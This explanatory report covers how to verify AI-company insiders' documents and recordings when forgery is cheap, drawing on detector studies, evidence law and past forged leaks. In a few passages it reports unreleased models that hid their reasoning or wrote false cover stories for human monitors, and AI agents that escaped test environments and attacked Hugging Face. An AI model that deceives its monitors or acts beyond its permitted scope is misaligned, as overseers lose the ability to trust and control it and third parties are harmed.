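# Verifying insider testimony about AI development when documents and recordings are easily forged

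## What has to be verified when an insider comes forward?

AI companies build and test their models in private and choose which results to publish. Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors and others whose work gives them access to unpublished information. An insider may talk to a reporter, file a report with a regulator or testify in public, and may bring documents or recordings. Verification means deciding how far to believe what the insider offers.

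Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for regulators, the public and even AI workers to find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. That may be slightly overstated, because outsiders notice some incidents themselves. OpenAI disclosed a July 2026 attack by its AI agents on the start-up Hugging Face after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two fellow whistleblower advocates. But while an attack leaves traces with its victim, an internal test result or training practice usually leaves none outside the company. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources discussed unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI with the news site Axios. Some described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false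 "cover story" for human monitors, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, but few outsiders can run those models to check such accounts.

Insiders used to support their accounts with a staff badge, a screenshot, an internal memo or a voice recording. Anyone can now fake these, as someone posing as a food-delivery whistleblower did with a badge in early 2026. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report on journalism and AI, points out that the websites, records and voices on the phone that reporters once used to check a document can also be faked, so reporters now need several other facts to establish each one.

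### Four separate questions

When an insider comes forward, investigators have to check whether the source is really an insider, whether the document or recording is authentic, whether its contents are true, and whether it is complete or was picked to mislead. People tend to treat these as the single question of whether the material is "real", but a good answer to one often leaves the others unanswered.

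A source's identity is easiest to verify when the source goes public. Jacob Coxon, speaking by name as a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 that AI companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Either company could quickly contradict a false claim to have worked there. Readers of the Axios article have no such check on its unnamed sources. Anonymity is common. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, had published 22 cases from AI and technology companies by March 2026, and 16 of them were anonymous.

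Having internal material is weaker evidence of identity than it looks. Independent security researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. A stranger could therefore hold genuine messages, and confirming that someone is an employee doesn't rule out that their messages could be forged.

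An item is authentic if its stated author made it at the stated time and nobody has altered it since. The same New York Times story centres on emails in which two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The newspaper viewed the messages. They are authentic only if those employees sent those words to those executives months before the models broke out of their test environments. An email written in August and backdated to the spring would not be authentic, even if every worry in it were well founded.

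If the emails are authentic, they prove that two people gave a warning and got an answer. They do not prove that the monitoring was inadequate, because an authentic document can contain honest mistakes, exaggerations and lies. The later attack on Hugging Face makes the warning look better founded, but it does not establish that the monitoring these employees wanted would have prevented the attack. Schellmann and colleagues make the same distinction about a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. An investigator can confirm that the photograph is genuine and still not know whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile.

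Completeness is perhaps the hardest of the four to verify, because inspecting one report doesn't show which other reports exist. Suppose an insider leaks a genuine, accurate evaluation report in which a model gives usable help with a cyberattack in 40% of trials. The company abandoned that version, retrained the model and got a far lower figure before release, but the insider left out the second report. Companies can also mislead by selection. AIWI's case summaries include an allegation that Meta submitted a specially optimised model to benchmarks instead of the version the public could use, though AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate its summaries. Scores obtained that way could be genuine and still give a false picture of the public model.

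### Testimony, documents and recordings

Testimony is a person's own account of what they saw, heard or did. Documents and recordings have long seemed to be better evidence because they exist apart from the person who hands them over, who might lie. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) argue in *Deepest Fakes* that if fakes became free to make and impossible to tell from genuine media, recordings would have roughly the same standing as testimony has always had. They add that courts have centuries of practice with evidence that anyone can falsify.

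Verifying testimony depends on checking the account more than on spotting liars. In research that Diamantis and colleagues cite, people distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and experts do not do much better. English and American courts once dealt with this problem by refusing to hear whole classes of witness, including anyone with a personal interest in the outcome. Legislatures began abolishing those rules in the 1840s. Courts came to rely on cross-examination and on context, meaning whether an account is consistent and whether it fits facts that the witness does not control.

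That history is relevant to AI insiders, many of whom have a grievance, a cause or shares in the company. These interests justify questioning a witness closely but are a poor reason to ignore one. Under questioning, a witness can also add details that a file doesn't contain. If a PDF gives only the headline number from an evaluation, an engineer who ran it can explain how many trials there were, which version the team tested and what happened to the results.

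Testimony alone can leave a dispute unresolved. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which all three dispute. According to Koch, one of them, Jasmine Wang, said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Nobody doubts that the three were insiders, but it is their word against the company's. A trustworthy access log would provide evidence that further statements from either side could not.

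### How far a piece of evidence should move a listener

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true. Diamantis and colleagues quote a closely related definition from the philosopher Don Fallis, who holds that a signal carries information about a state of the world when the signal is more likely in that state than outside it. The bigger the difference, the more information the signal carries.

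To apply the ratio, a listener expresses the starting belief as odds and multiplies:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a reporter hears that a company's unreleased model escaped its test environment and that managers hid the escape. The reporter gives the story a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a detailed internal incident report arrives. The reporter estimates that such a report would have a 50% chance of turning up if the story were true, but only a 1% chance if it were false, because faking the names, formatting and jargon would take a skilled person weeks. The report is therefore 50 times as likely if the story is true, which raises the odds to 50 to 9 and the probability from 10% to about 85% (50/59).

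Suppose forgery becomes easy enough that a false story would come with an equally detailed report 25% of the time. The ratio drops to 50/25, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the probability reaches only 2/11, about 18%. An honest insider could submit an identical report in both cases, but would be less credible in the second because other people could have forged one like it.

The severity of this problem depends on how often people actually forge evidence, not on how easily they could. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies to Fallis that deepfakes may well produce more false positives and yet pose a negligible threat. The example is compatible with that view, since if cheap tools raised the 1% only to 2%, the ratio would be 25 and the probability would still be about 74%. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, adds that social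 norms govern how people make and share recordings, and that photography survived a long history of manipulation. Diamantis and colleagues doubt that such norms would hold in a courtroom, where the parties have strong motives to cheat and little fear of detection. Anonymous leaks seem closer to the courtroom than to professional photography, since an anonymous forger has no reputation to lose.

A convincing manner is weak evidence on this scale. If listeners correctly identified 54% of truths and 54% of lies, their impression that a speaker was honest would have a ratio of 54 to 46, or about 1.17. That would raise the reporter's 10% to less than 12%.

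The likelihood ratio also depends on the claim being tested. The same document can have a huge ratio for who wrote it and a small one for whether what it says is true. Take an email in which an employee warned that a test was unsafe. Suppose, again for illustration, that staff send such warnings before 80% of tests that go wrong and 40% of tests that go fine. The email then has a ratio of only 2 as evidence that this test was unsafe, even if there is no doubt about who sent it.

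### What each audience needs

The probability a listener should require depends on what they plan to do. An 18% chance of a hidden escape is far too low for a reporter to print the story as fact. It may be enough for a regulator to ask the company for its incident log, because asking takes little effort and can produce much better evidence. The regulator should want a much higher probability before imposing a fine. Transformer describes two recent aids to insiders who go to the authorities: a secure reporting tool in the EU and wider whistleblower protection under California's SB 53. Both should bring in more reports, but officials will still have to decide which ones to pursue.

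Newsrooms use house rules such as the "two-source rule", along with editing, legal review and sometimes a dedicated fact-checker. Schellmann and colleagues warn that these safeguards weaken when deadlines are tight and staff are few. Most of the checking also happens out of public view, so readers are in the weakest position to judge a story. They seldom learn who the source is, often never see the file, and cannot question anyone. They can reasonably ask reporters to explain how they checked the story, so that the newspaper's judgement is open to criticism even if its source stays hidden.

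In American courts, the judge first decides whether jurors may see an item of evidence, and the jurors then decide how much weight to give it. Under *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that side claims. Testimony from a witness with knowledge can be enough. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, contrasts two standards of proof for such preliminary questions. Under the first, a preponderance of the evidence, the fact must be more likely than not. Under the second, which is easier to meet and whose wording Rule 901 uses, it is enough that a jury could reasonably find the fact. Jurors may therefore see a leaked memo that the judge personally doubts.

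In *What Authentication Requires*, Johnson (2025) favours the view that the side offering an item of evidence has to prove only what it claims about the item. Most courts also ask for proof of every fact on which the item's relevance depends. In the California murder case *People v. Walker*, police found photographs of handguns on the defendant's phone. The defence objected that nobody had shown the guns to be real, let alone that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court took the narrower view and upheld the use of the photographs as "just that––gun photos found on defendant's phone". The difference matters for a leaked spreadsheet of test scores, because it is much easier to show that the file came from an engineer's work laptop than to show that it holds the final results for the model on sale.

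### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Three cryptographic tools can help to show that a file is authentic, and each covers a different part of the definition.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, it is usually written as 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. If a reporter publishes the hash of a leaked report on Monday and releases the report a year later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed since Monday. The hash doesn't show whether the report was forged or altered before then, because a forged file can be hashed in the same way as a genuine one.

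A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software combines the secret key with the file's hash to make a code, which anyone can test with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. It does not show who used the key, since someone may have stolen it or a whole department may share it, and it helps only if the public key belongs to the supposed signer. Signers can also put a false date on a file or sign a false statement. C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed records to media, has the same limit. Schellmann and colleagues explain that such a record can confirm which camera took a picture and how someone edited it, but not that the scene was what it appeared to be.

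A trusted timestamp lets anyone confirm that a file existed by a certain time. The holder sends the file's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the file. The file may be much older, and the service checks neither its author nor its contents, so a forger can get a valid timestamp for a fake. A timestamp is valuable when it predates an event that a forger could not have foreseen. If the two OpenAI employees had timestamped their emails on the day they sent them, nobody could plausibly argue that someone wrote them after the attack on Hugging Face. A sceptic could still reasonably ask whether the employees had timestamped many different warnings and revealed only the one that came true.

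## How easy is forgery now, and can the file itself give it away?

On 2 January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user posted what looked like an insider's confession. The user claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large, unnamed food-delivery company. According to the post, the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look fast and gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted badly paid orders without hesitating supposedly stopped seeing better-paid ones. The post got about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it got more than 36 million views on X.

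The Reddit post was a hoax. The fullest account is Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, by Casey Newton, a technology reporter the poster tried to deceive directly.

### The badge and the 18-page report

Newton messaged the poster through Reddit and offered to talk on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The poster replied nine minutes later. The poster wanted to stay anonymous, as real sources usually do, and complained that other newsrooms had asked for too much personal information. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the poster offered a staff badge with the name hidden, then sent a photo of what appeared to be an Uber Eats badge.

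Newton asked for more, and the next morning the poster sent an 18-page report dated October 2024. It was marked "Confidential" on every page and named a "Marketplace Dynamics Group" at Uber as its author. Its charts and formulas described the AI system behind the desperation score. It also supported the post's other allegations, including some about evading regulators that had no obvious place in a technical paper. Newton admits believing it at first, lacking the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense.

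The poster then mentioned that other reporters had the document too, and asked when Newton would publish. Newton asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain the report. "Not really," the poster replied. Now suspicious, Newton uploaded the badge to Google's chatbot Gemini, which can check for SynthID, an invisible watermark in images made with Google's AI tools. According to Gemini's reply, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. Newton told the poster they could not continue without a real name and a LinkedIn profile. The poster said goodbye and deleted the Signal account a few hours later.

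Newton also showed the report to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes. The engineer said that companies describe their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not write down sinister plans to exploit people and evade regulators.

A few years earlier, the report's length alone would have been good evidence that it was real, because hardly anyone would write 18 technical pages to trick a reporter. Newton thinks AI can now produce such a report within minutes and a badge within seconds. The forger can also send the same file to many newsrooms. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes Alex Schultz of the newsletter Hard Reset, who exchanged messages with the same person and says the document went out to journalists in the hope that one would publish it. Nobody seems to have printed the report as fact, but some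 outlets had already lent credibility to the original post, according to Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*.

### Which checks worked, and which were lucky

The watermark gave Newton the clearest result, but only because the forger happened to use a Google tool. Gemini would have found no watermark if the badge had come from a generator that doesn't add one.

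Other checks would have worked whatever software the forger used. Harry Campbell, founder of the website The Rideshare Guy, noticed that the post got priority delivery wrong. Customers who pay for it get their food first when a driver is carrying several orders, as Restaurant Business reported. Uber also told The Verge that badges with Uber Eats branding do not exist, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*.

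A company's general denial is much weaker evidence than that detail about the badge. Pringle (2026) reported in *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim* that DoorDash's chief executive called the alleged conduct "appalling" and said the post was not about DoorDash, but a guilty company would probably have denied it too. Any Uber employee, by contrast, could confirm or contradict the design of a badge.

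The engineer's reading was valuable for a similar reason, since it drew on knowledge the forger lacked. It would have been less useful against a forger who had worked at such a company or had a few genuine reports to imitate. The request for a colleague is harder to assess. An honest insider might refuse because approaching a colleague would reveal the leak, and might also refuse to give a name. The refusal looked bad here mainly because the poster was also pushing for quick publication.

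### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

An image generator can add an invisible watermark by making tiny changes to an image that follow a hidden pattern. The matching detector measures how closely an image fits that pattern, and a close fit is very unlikely to happen by chance. The detector can therefore identify an image as AI-generated even if it has no visible flaws.

A watermark detector only helps if the image has a watermark. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, point out that not every commercial generator adds one and that open-weight generators, which people can run on their own computers, don't. People can also remove watermarks. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of forged badges carry a watermark that a reporter's tool can detect. The other 70% pass the check, as do all unedited photos of genuine badges. A clean result is then only about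 1.4 times as likely for a genuine badge as for a forged one, which is a very small likelihood ratio.

A fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread in July 2026, and detection tools eventually identified it by its watermark. A few days later, his office released an authentic photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was genuine, according to *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026).

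A positive result also needs care, because Gemini's message to Newton covered editing as well as generation. An honest insider who used a Google tool to hide the name on a real badge might get a similar message, so it makes sense to ask for the original before dismissing the source.

Asking a chatbot whether a picture looks real is different from checking it for a watermark. Staff of the human rights group WITNESS used Google's Nano Banana to make a fake security-camera image of Times Square, then showed it to ChatGPT and Gemini. Both chatbots confidently called it genuine and pointed out the landmarks, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*.

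### Plain text and PDFs

A text detector has little to examine in a typed memo, or a PDF of one, except the words. The Verge ran the 586-word Reddit post through eight tools. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated it likely AI-generated, ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it human-written, and ChatGPT's result was inconclusive. One post cannot show which tool is most accurate, but a reporter who used only one tool could have concluded either that AI probably wrote the post or that a human did.

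The best commercial detectors do much better than that on large collections of text of known origin. But they need enough text, because they combine many weak clues, such as how predictable each word is. Suppose an AI is 1.2 times as likely as a person to write each sentence of a document, and the sentences are independent clues. Twenty such sentences give a likelihood ratio of about 38 (1.2 to the 20th power). Three sentences give only 1.7, and many internal emails and chat messages are no longer than that.

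The bigger problem is that a document written by AI is not necessarily forged. Several Slashdot readers pointed out that a real whistleblower might have a chatbot rewrite a true account to hide a recognisable style. Engineers may also use AI to draft genuine reports. Conversely, someone can forge a document by changing a single figure in a real one, and a detector would correctly label the text as human-written.

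### Screenshots, chat logs and photographed pages

A user can forge a chat without an image generator by changing the words that a web page displays on a desktop computer and then taking a screenshot. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), a paper on how online platforms handle users' reports, describes moderators who ask for a screen recording instead. They sometimes ask the user to refresh the page while recording, which should bring back the original words. Even then, the moderators cannot be sure who was talking, because most platforms show only a username and picture in a conversation, and a forger can copy both with a fake account. Image detectors don't help with either kind of forgery because the screenshot itself hasn't been edited.

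Detectors also have trouble with screenshots that AI has generated from scratch. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detection methods on 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images full of text. About four-fifths were screenshots and the rest showed paper documents. The best method, GAPL, classified 79.3% of the images correctly, accepting 82.5% of the real ones and catching 76.2% of the fakes. Most of the others were heavily biased towards calling images real. GPT-5.4, for example, accepted 97.4% of the real images but caught only 37.8% of the fakes.

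Compression made the results much worse. Many detectors rely on faint traces in an image's fine detail, which JPEG compression discards to save space. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the images more heavily, GAPL's accuracy fell to 57.1%, and another detector, DFFreq, labeled every image real. Random noise made DFFreq label nearly 99% of the real images fake. Leaked images often go through several apps before a reporter sees them, and each app may compress them again.

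AI-image detectors also miss many fake photographs of documents. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 545 photographs of real documents, including books, receipts and tickets, and had AI models produce new versions of them. They set each of six detectors to accept 95% of the real images. The best then caught 59% of the fake documents, compared with 73% of fakes based on ordinary photographs. The traces of AI tended to be concentrated in small parts of the page, which detectors can miss because they commonly examine only the centre of an image.

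The two studies differ on whether a lot of text makes detection harder. Fu and colleagues found stronger clues in the parts of a page with more text, while Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors did worse on images with more text. The second result may be partly an artefact of scoring real and fake images together. One detector Zhang and colleagues tested, Gram-Net, got 89% right among the images with the least text but only 46% among those with the most. Because Gram-Net accepted 97% of real images overall and caught fewer than 10% of fakes, its accuracy would drop sharply if the group with the least text contained far more real images. Fu and colleagues held the false-alarm rate fixed, which makes their result easier to interpret.

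### Photographs

Tan and colleagues tested whether people could tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, using the kinds of images submitted in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten real and ten AI-generated images. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, they missed 35% of the fakes and called 36% of the real photographs fake. They did no better than guessing on images from the two strongest generators.

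People were especially likely to reject genuine receipts, rejecting 51% of them. They often pointed to creases, warping or uneven text, which are normal on cheap printed paper. A hurried photo of a real internal document could easily raise the same suspicion.

Four general-purpose AI models made the opposite mistake. They never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 6% of the images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect. Across the whole set, three specialised detectors from 2020 to 2023 did worse than the general-purpose models, and the best of them caught 9% of the fakes. Consulting several models helped less than one might expect, because they tended to miss the same images. All four missed the same 39% of the fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

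Results for portraits are much more encouraging. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 AI models with 1,667 adults, who were right 85% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. When the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples, the models changed their answers at least once on about a quarter of the images.

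These models are newer than the ones Tan and colleagues tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Results also depend heavily on the images. The fake portraits came from the July 2025 versions of two generators, and all were clean pictures of a single face. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged only 54% on deliberately difficult pictures. A reporter looking at a leaked photo seldom knows which test's images it most resembles.

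### Voice recordings

People are poor at judging whether the voice in a leaked recording of an executive is really the executive's, and whether a person or a machine produced it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time.

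Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran a much larger test as an online game. The 1,768 players heard real speech mixed with clips from 138 voice-generation systems, and correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real clips. They were therefore only about 2.2 times as likely to call a clip real when it was real as when it was fake.

In a 2021 version of the game, with older fakes, players had identified 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people distrust real speech more but have not become worse at hearing the signs of a fake. That seems only partly right, because people who call more clips fake should catch more fakes, and players in the newer study did not. This suggests that the fakes have also become harder to detect. The comparison is rough because both sets of clips changed between the two studies.

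Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time, far more often than the players. However, Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice-generation software, and the researchers trained the detector partly on internal data. The detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from systems built like language models. Many of the newer open-source generators are built this way, and a forger can choose to use one of them.

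### Video

Fake video of a person talking is now about as hard to spot as fake photographs. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed silent five-second clips to about 118 students, mostly from technical universities. The students recognised 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes. They did worst on clips that a model called LTX 2.3 had made from a single real frame. They called 25% of these fake, but they also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they could apparently see almost no difference. LTX 2.3 took about three minutes to make each clip on one high-end chip. A longer video with sound would give viewers more clues.

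Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detectors, scoring each by how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50%. Two detectors that had scored above 92% on an earlier collection of face swaps and talking faces fell to 50% and 63% on the new clips. The best of the nine reached 70%.

The main reason is that a detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data. All nine detectors had trained on a 2019 collection of real footage in which software had altered the faces. Newer generators create the whole scene, so a detector trained to look for oddities around a face may find nothing. Retraining can help: after the researchers retrained the strongest detector on clips from one new generator, it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial systems, none of which had supplied its training clips. But retraining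 on a second generator barely changed the average, and retraining on a third lowered it, so new training data may not prepare a detector for the next generator.

Experts with more time and context can still disagree. In June 2025, Iranian state media broadcast a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Investigators matched the buildings to the location and declared the video genuine, but AI-detection specialists noticed odd blurring and an explosion that seemed to behave wrongly. In the Reuters Institute article, WITNESS staff described the video's authenticity as unresolved, although nobody doubted that the strike had happened. A video from inside an AI company would probably be harder to check, since outsiders have no public pictures of most meeting rooms to compare it with.

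### What a detector would do with 100 tips

The probability that a flagged file is fake depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of files reaching the reporter that are forged.

Suppose a newsroom receives 100 tips, each with a photographed document, and that AI generated five of the documents. The newsroom uses the best detector from the test by Fu and colleagues, which caught 59% of fake documents and wrongly flagged 5% of real ones. Rounded to whole tips, the results would be:

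| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Genuine | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Only three of the eight flagged documents, about 38%, are forged. A clean result lowers the chance of forgery from 5% to about 2%. If 50 of the 100 documents were forged, the same detector would flag about 30 forgeries and two or three genuine documents, so a flagged document would have a 92% chance of being fake.

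Catching every forgery would not solve the problem if it meant more false alarms. With Claude Fable 5's error rates on portraits, the newsroom would catch all five forgeries but also flag about 22 genuine documents, so fewer than one in five flagged documents would be fake.

These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would work on real leaks, which may come from newer generators or have been compressed more than the test images. Even at the published rates, an editor who rejected every document the first detector flagged would reject five genuine leaks along with three forgeries, and would still accept two other forgeries.

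## How were forged leaks exposed in the past?

Investigators exposed most of the famous forged leaks by testing paper and ink, finding mistakes in the text or layout, asking where a document had come from, or comparing it with an original. They did this without software that rates files as real or fake. A forger with AI can get round some of these methods much more easily than others.

### The Hitler Diaries and the test of the paper

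In April 1983 the West German magazine Stern announced that it had Hitler's private diaries. Konrad Kujau, a dealer in Nazi memorabilia, had forged all of them. Stern's reporter Gerd Heidemann had been buying them from Kujau since 1981, and the magazine had paid about 9.3 million marks for some sixty volumes.

In 1982 Stern gave handwriting specialists a small sample of the material, and they concluded that Hitler had written it. But the comparison samples Stern supplied included papers from Heidemann's own collection, which Kujau had also forged. One specialist correctly found that the same person had written both documents, but assumed that the person was Hitler. A match of this kind is evidence against the diaries, because a page by Hitler should not match Kujau's handwriting.

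The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper saw the forged Hitler diaries in a Swiss bank and vouched for them, partly because there were so many volumes. People had made the same mistake in 1957, when Amalia and Rosa Panvini, an Italian mother and daughter, produced thirty volumes of forged Mussolini diaries. These fooled Mussolini's son and an expert, and at first there seemed to be too many volumes for anyone to have forged. The Panvinis were convicted in 1960.

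The West German Federal Archives declared the Hitler Diaries forged on 6 May 1983, eleven days after Stern's press conference. Laboratory tests had found a whitening agent in the paper that manufacturers did not use until after the war. The text also repeated passages from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, including the editor's mistakes. Stern had held some of the volumes for two years by then, and properly testing a single page early on could have saved it most of the money it paid for the diaries.

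### The Niger letters and the minister who had resigned

A former Italian spy offered a journalist at an Italian magazine a set of letters about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, and in October 2002 the magazine gave them to the American embassy in Rome. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of a recent Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Africa. It is disputed how far the letters persuaded anyone, since British officials said they had separate intelligence, but one American official told reporters "We fell for it", according to Democracy Now!

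The United States gave the letters to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, in February 2003. It expressed doubts about them at the time, according to *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a declassified CIA memo. On 7 March the IAEA's director told the UN Security Council that the letters were "not authentic". Inspectors had compared the letters' form, format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The comparison reportedly took only hours.

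The forger had mixed up letterheads, confused dates and copied signatures badly. One letter bore the name of a minister who had resigned 11 years earlier, according to The Irish Times' *No answers to questions on blatant forgeries that helped spur Iraq war*. Two officials in Niger later told the newspaper that their government had never seen the letters. When the newspaper gave them copies downloaded at a local internet café, one scoffed at the errors. Governments had debated the letters for months without showing them to the people best placed to spot the mistakes.

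Exposing the letters as forgeries did not settle whether Iraq had sought uranium. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) calls the specific allegations unfounded, but adds that the forgery did not show that Iraq had never tried to import uranium. In 2004, a British inquiry judged from other intelligence that the claim that Iraq had sought uranium was well founded, though critics have disputed that judgement. Exposing a forgery removes one reason to believe a claim, but any other evidence has to be weighed separately.

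### The Killian memos and a source whose story changed

On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before the American presidential election, CBS News broadcast a story based on four memos. They were supposedly written in 1972 and 1973 by Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, who had died in 1984. According to the memos, Killian had been under pressure to treat George W. Bush, then a pilot in the Texas Air National Guard, better than Bush's conduct deserved.

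Within hours, people on political websites objected to the typography. The letters had proportional spacing, in which an "i" takes up less room than an "m", and few office typewriters of the early 1970s could do that. One blogger retyped a memo in Microsoft Word with the default settings and got an almost identical page. Defenders correctly replied that some IBM machines of the period had proportional type, but a typewriter in 1973 could have matched Word's spacing and line breaks only by a remarkable coincidence. The match was easier to explain as the work of a forger in 2004, who would probably have used Word.

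CBS had only copies, so nobody could date the ink or paper. It also had no account of who had held the memos since Killian supposedly wrote them. Its source, the former National Guard officer Bill Burkett, first said another Guardsman had supplied them. After the broadcast, Burkett admitted this was untrue and named a woman CBS could not find. On 20 September, twelve days after the broadcast, CBS said it could not prove the memos authentic and should not have used them. An outside panel appointed by CBS severely criticised the network's checking but did not reach a final verdict on whether the memos were forged. Gaps in the record of who held a document rarely prove forgery, but they can remove most of the reason to believe it.

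CBS had also shown the memos to the White House before the broadcast and been encouraged when officials did not dispute them. But those officials had no obvious way of knowing what Killian had kept in private files thirty years earlier. Killian's former secretary said that she had not typed the memos and thought they were fake, but that they reflected his real opinions.

### Tainted leaks and the value of an original

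A tainted leak is a release of genuine documents into which someone has mixed altered or forged ones. Foreign Policy's *Turns out You Can't Trust Russian Hackers Anymore* exposed a case in 2016. About three weeks later, in September, the security expert Bruce Schneier warned in *Organizational Doxing and Disinformation* that although forging thousands of documents was difficult, slipping one forgery into a real collection was much easier. He believed nobody had seen this happen yet, which surprised him.

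In that case, CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, published files in November 2015 that had been stolen from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grant-making network. Someone had altered them to suggest that the network funded the anti-corruption foundation of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. A website called DC Leaks later published unaltered copies of the same files, and Foreign Policy compared the two sets. The alterations had gone unexposed for nine months, and might have gone unexposed for much longer if the originals had stayed private.

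The forger also made small mistakes. One budget had a dollar amount in the approval date column. In a strategy document, the forger changed "news site" to "news sites" but left "an" in front of it. Compared with the original, these slips look like strong evidence of forgery, but a reader without it could easily have taken them for an office worker's typos.

*Tainted Leaks* (Hulcoop, Scott-Railton and colleagues, 2017), a report from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, examines a second case in detail. On 7 October 2016 David Satter, an American journalist banned from Russia, typed a password into a fake Google login page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut published several of his documents. Most showed no sign of alteration, but a report on an investigative journalism project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government, was very different from the original that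 Satter gave the researchers.

| Part of the report | Before: Satter's original | After: CyberBerkut's version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of articles listed | 14 | 24 |
| Where they appeared | Radio Liberty | A range of news outlets |
| Subjects | History, economics and politics | Ten additions, mostly about corruption around President Putin |
| References to Radio Liberty | Present throughout | Removed or changed in many places |
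| Risks to writers | A clause about working "without the protection of a full time job" | Clause deleted |
| Forthcoming work | No such entry | An article due in the newspaper Vedomosti on 24–25 October |

These changes made one broadcaster's project look like a secret American campaign to pay for attacks on Putin. Russia's state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the document revealed "over 20" hostile articles, a figure that depended on the ten additions.

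Checking those additions against public facts would not have exposed the forgery, because almost all of them were real articles, four under Navalny's name. Finding them might even have reassured a reporter. The forged document falsely claimed that Satter's project had supported them. Citizen Lab found no evidence that Vedomosti ever published the forthcoming article, so the forger may have made it up. If it was real, the forger may have been spying on its author.

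Hulcoop and colleagues published their comparison on 25 May 2017, seven months after the leak. Ron Deibert, who led the research, told technology reporter Greenberg (2017) that he knew of no earlier comparison of altered files from a hacking campaign with the originals. The researchers found strong circumstantial evidence of Russian government sponsorship, but nothing conclusive.

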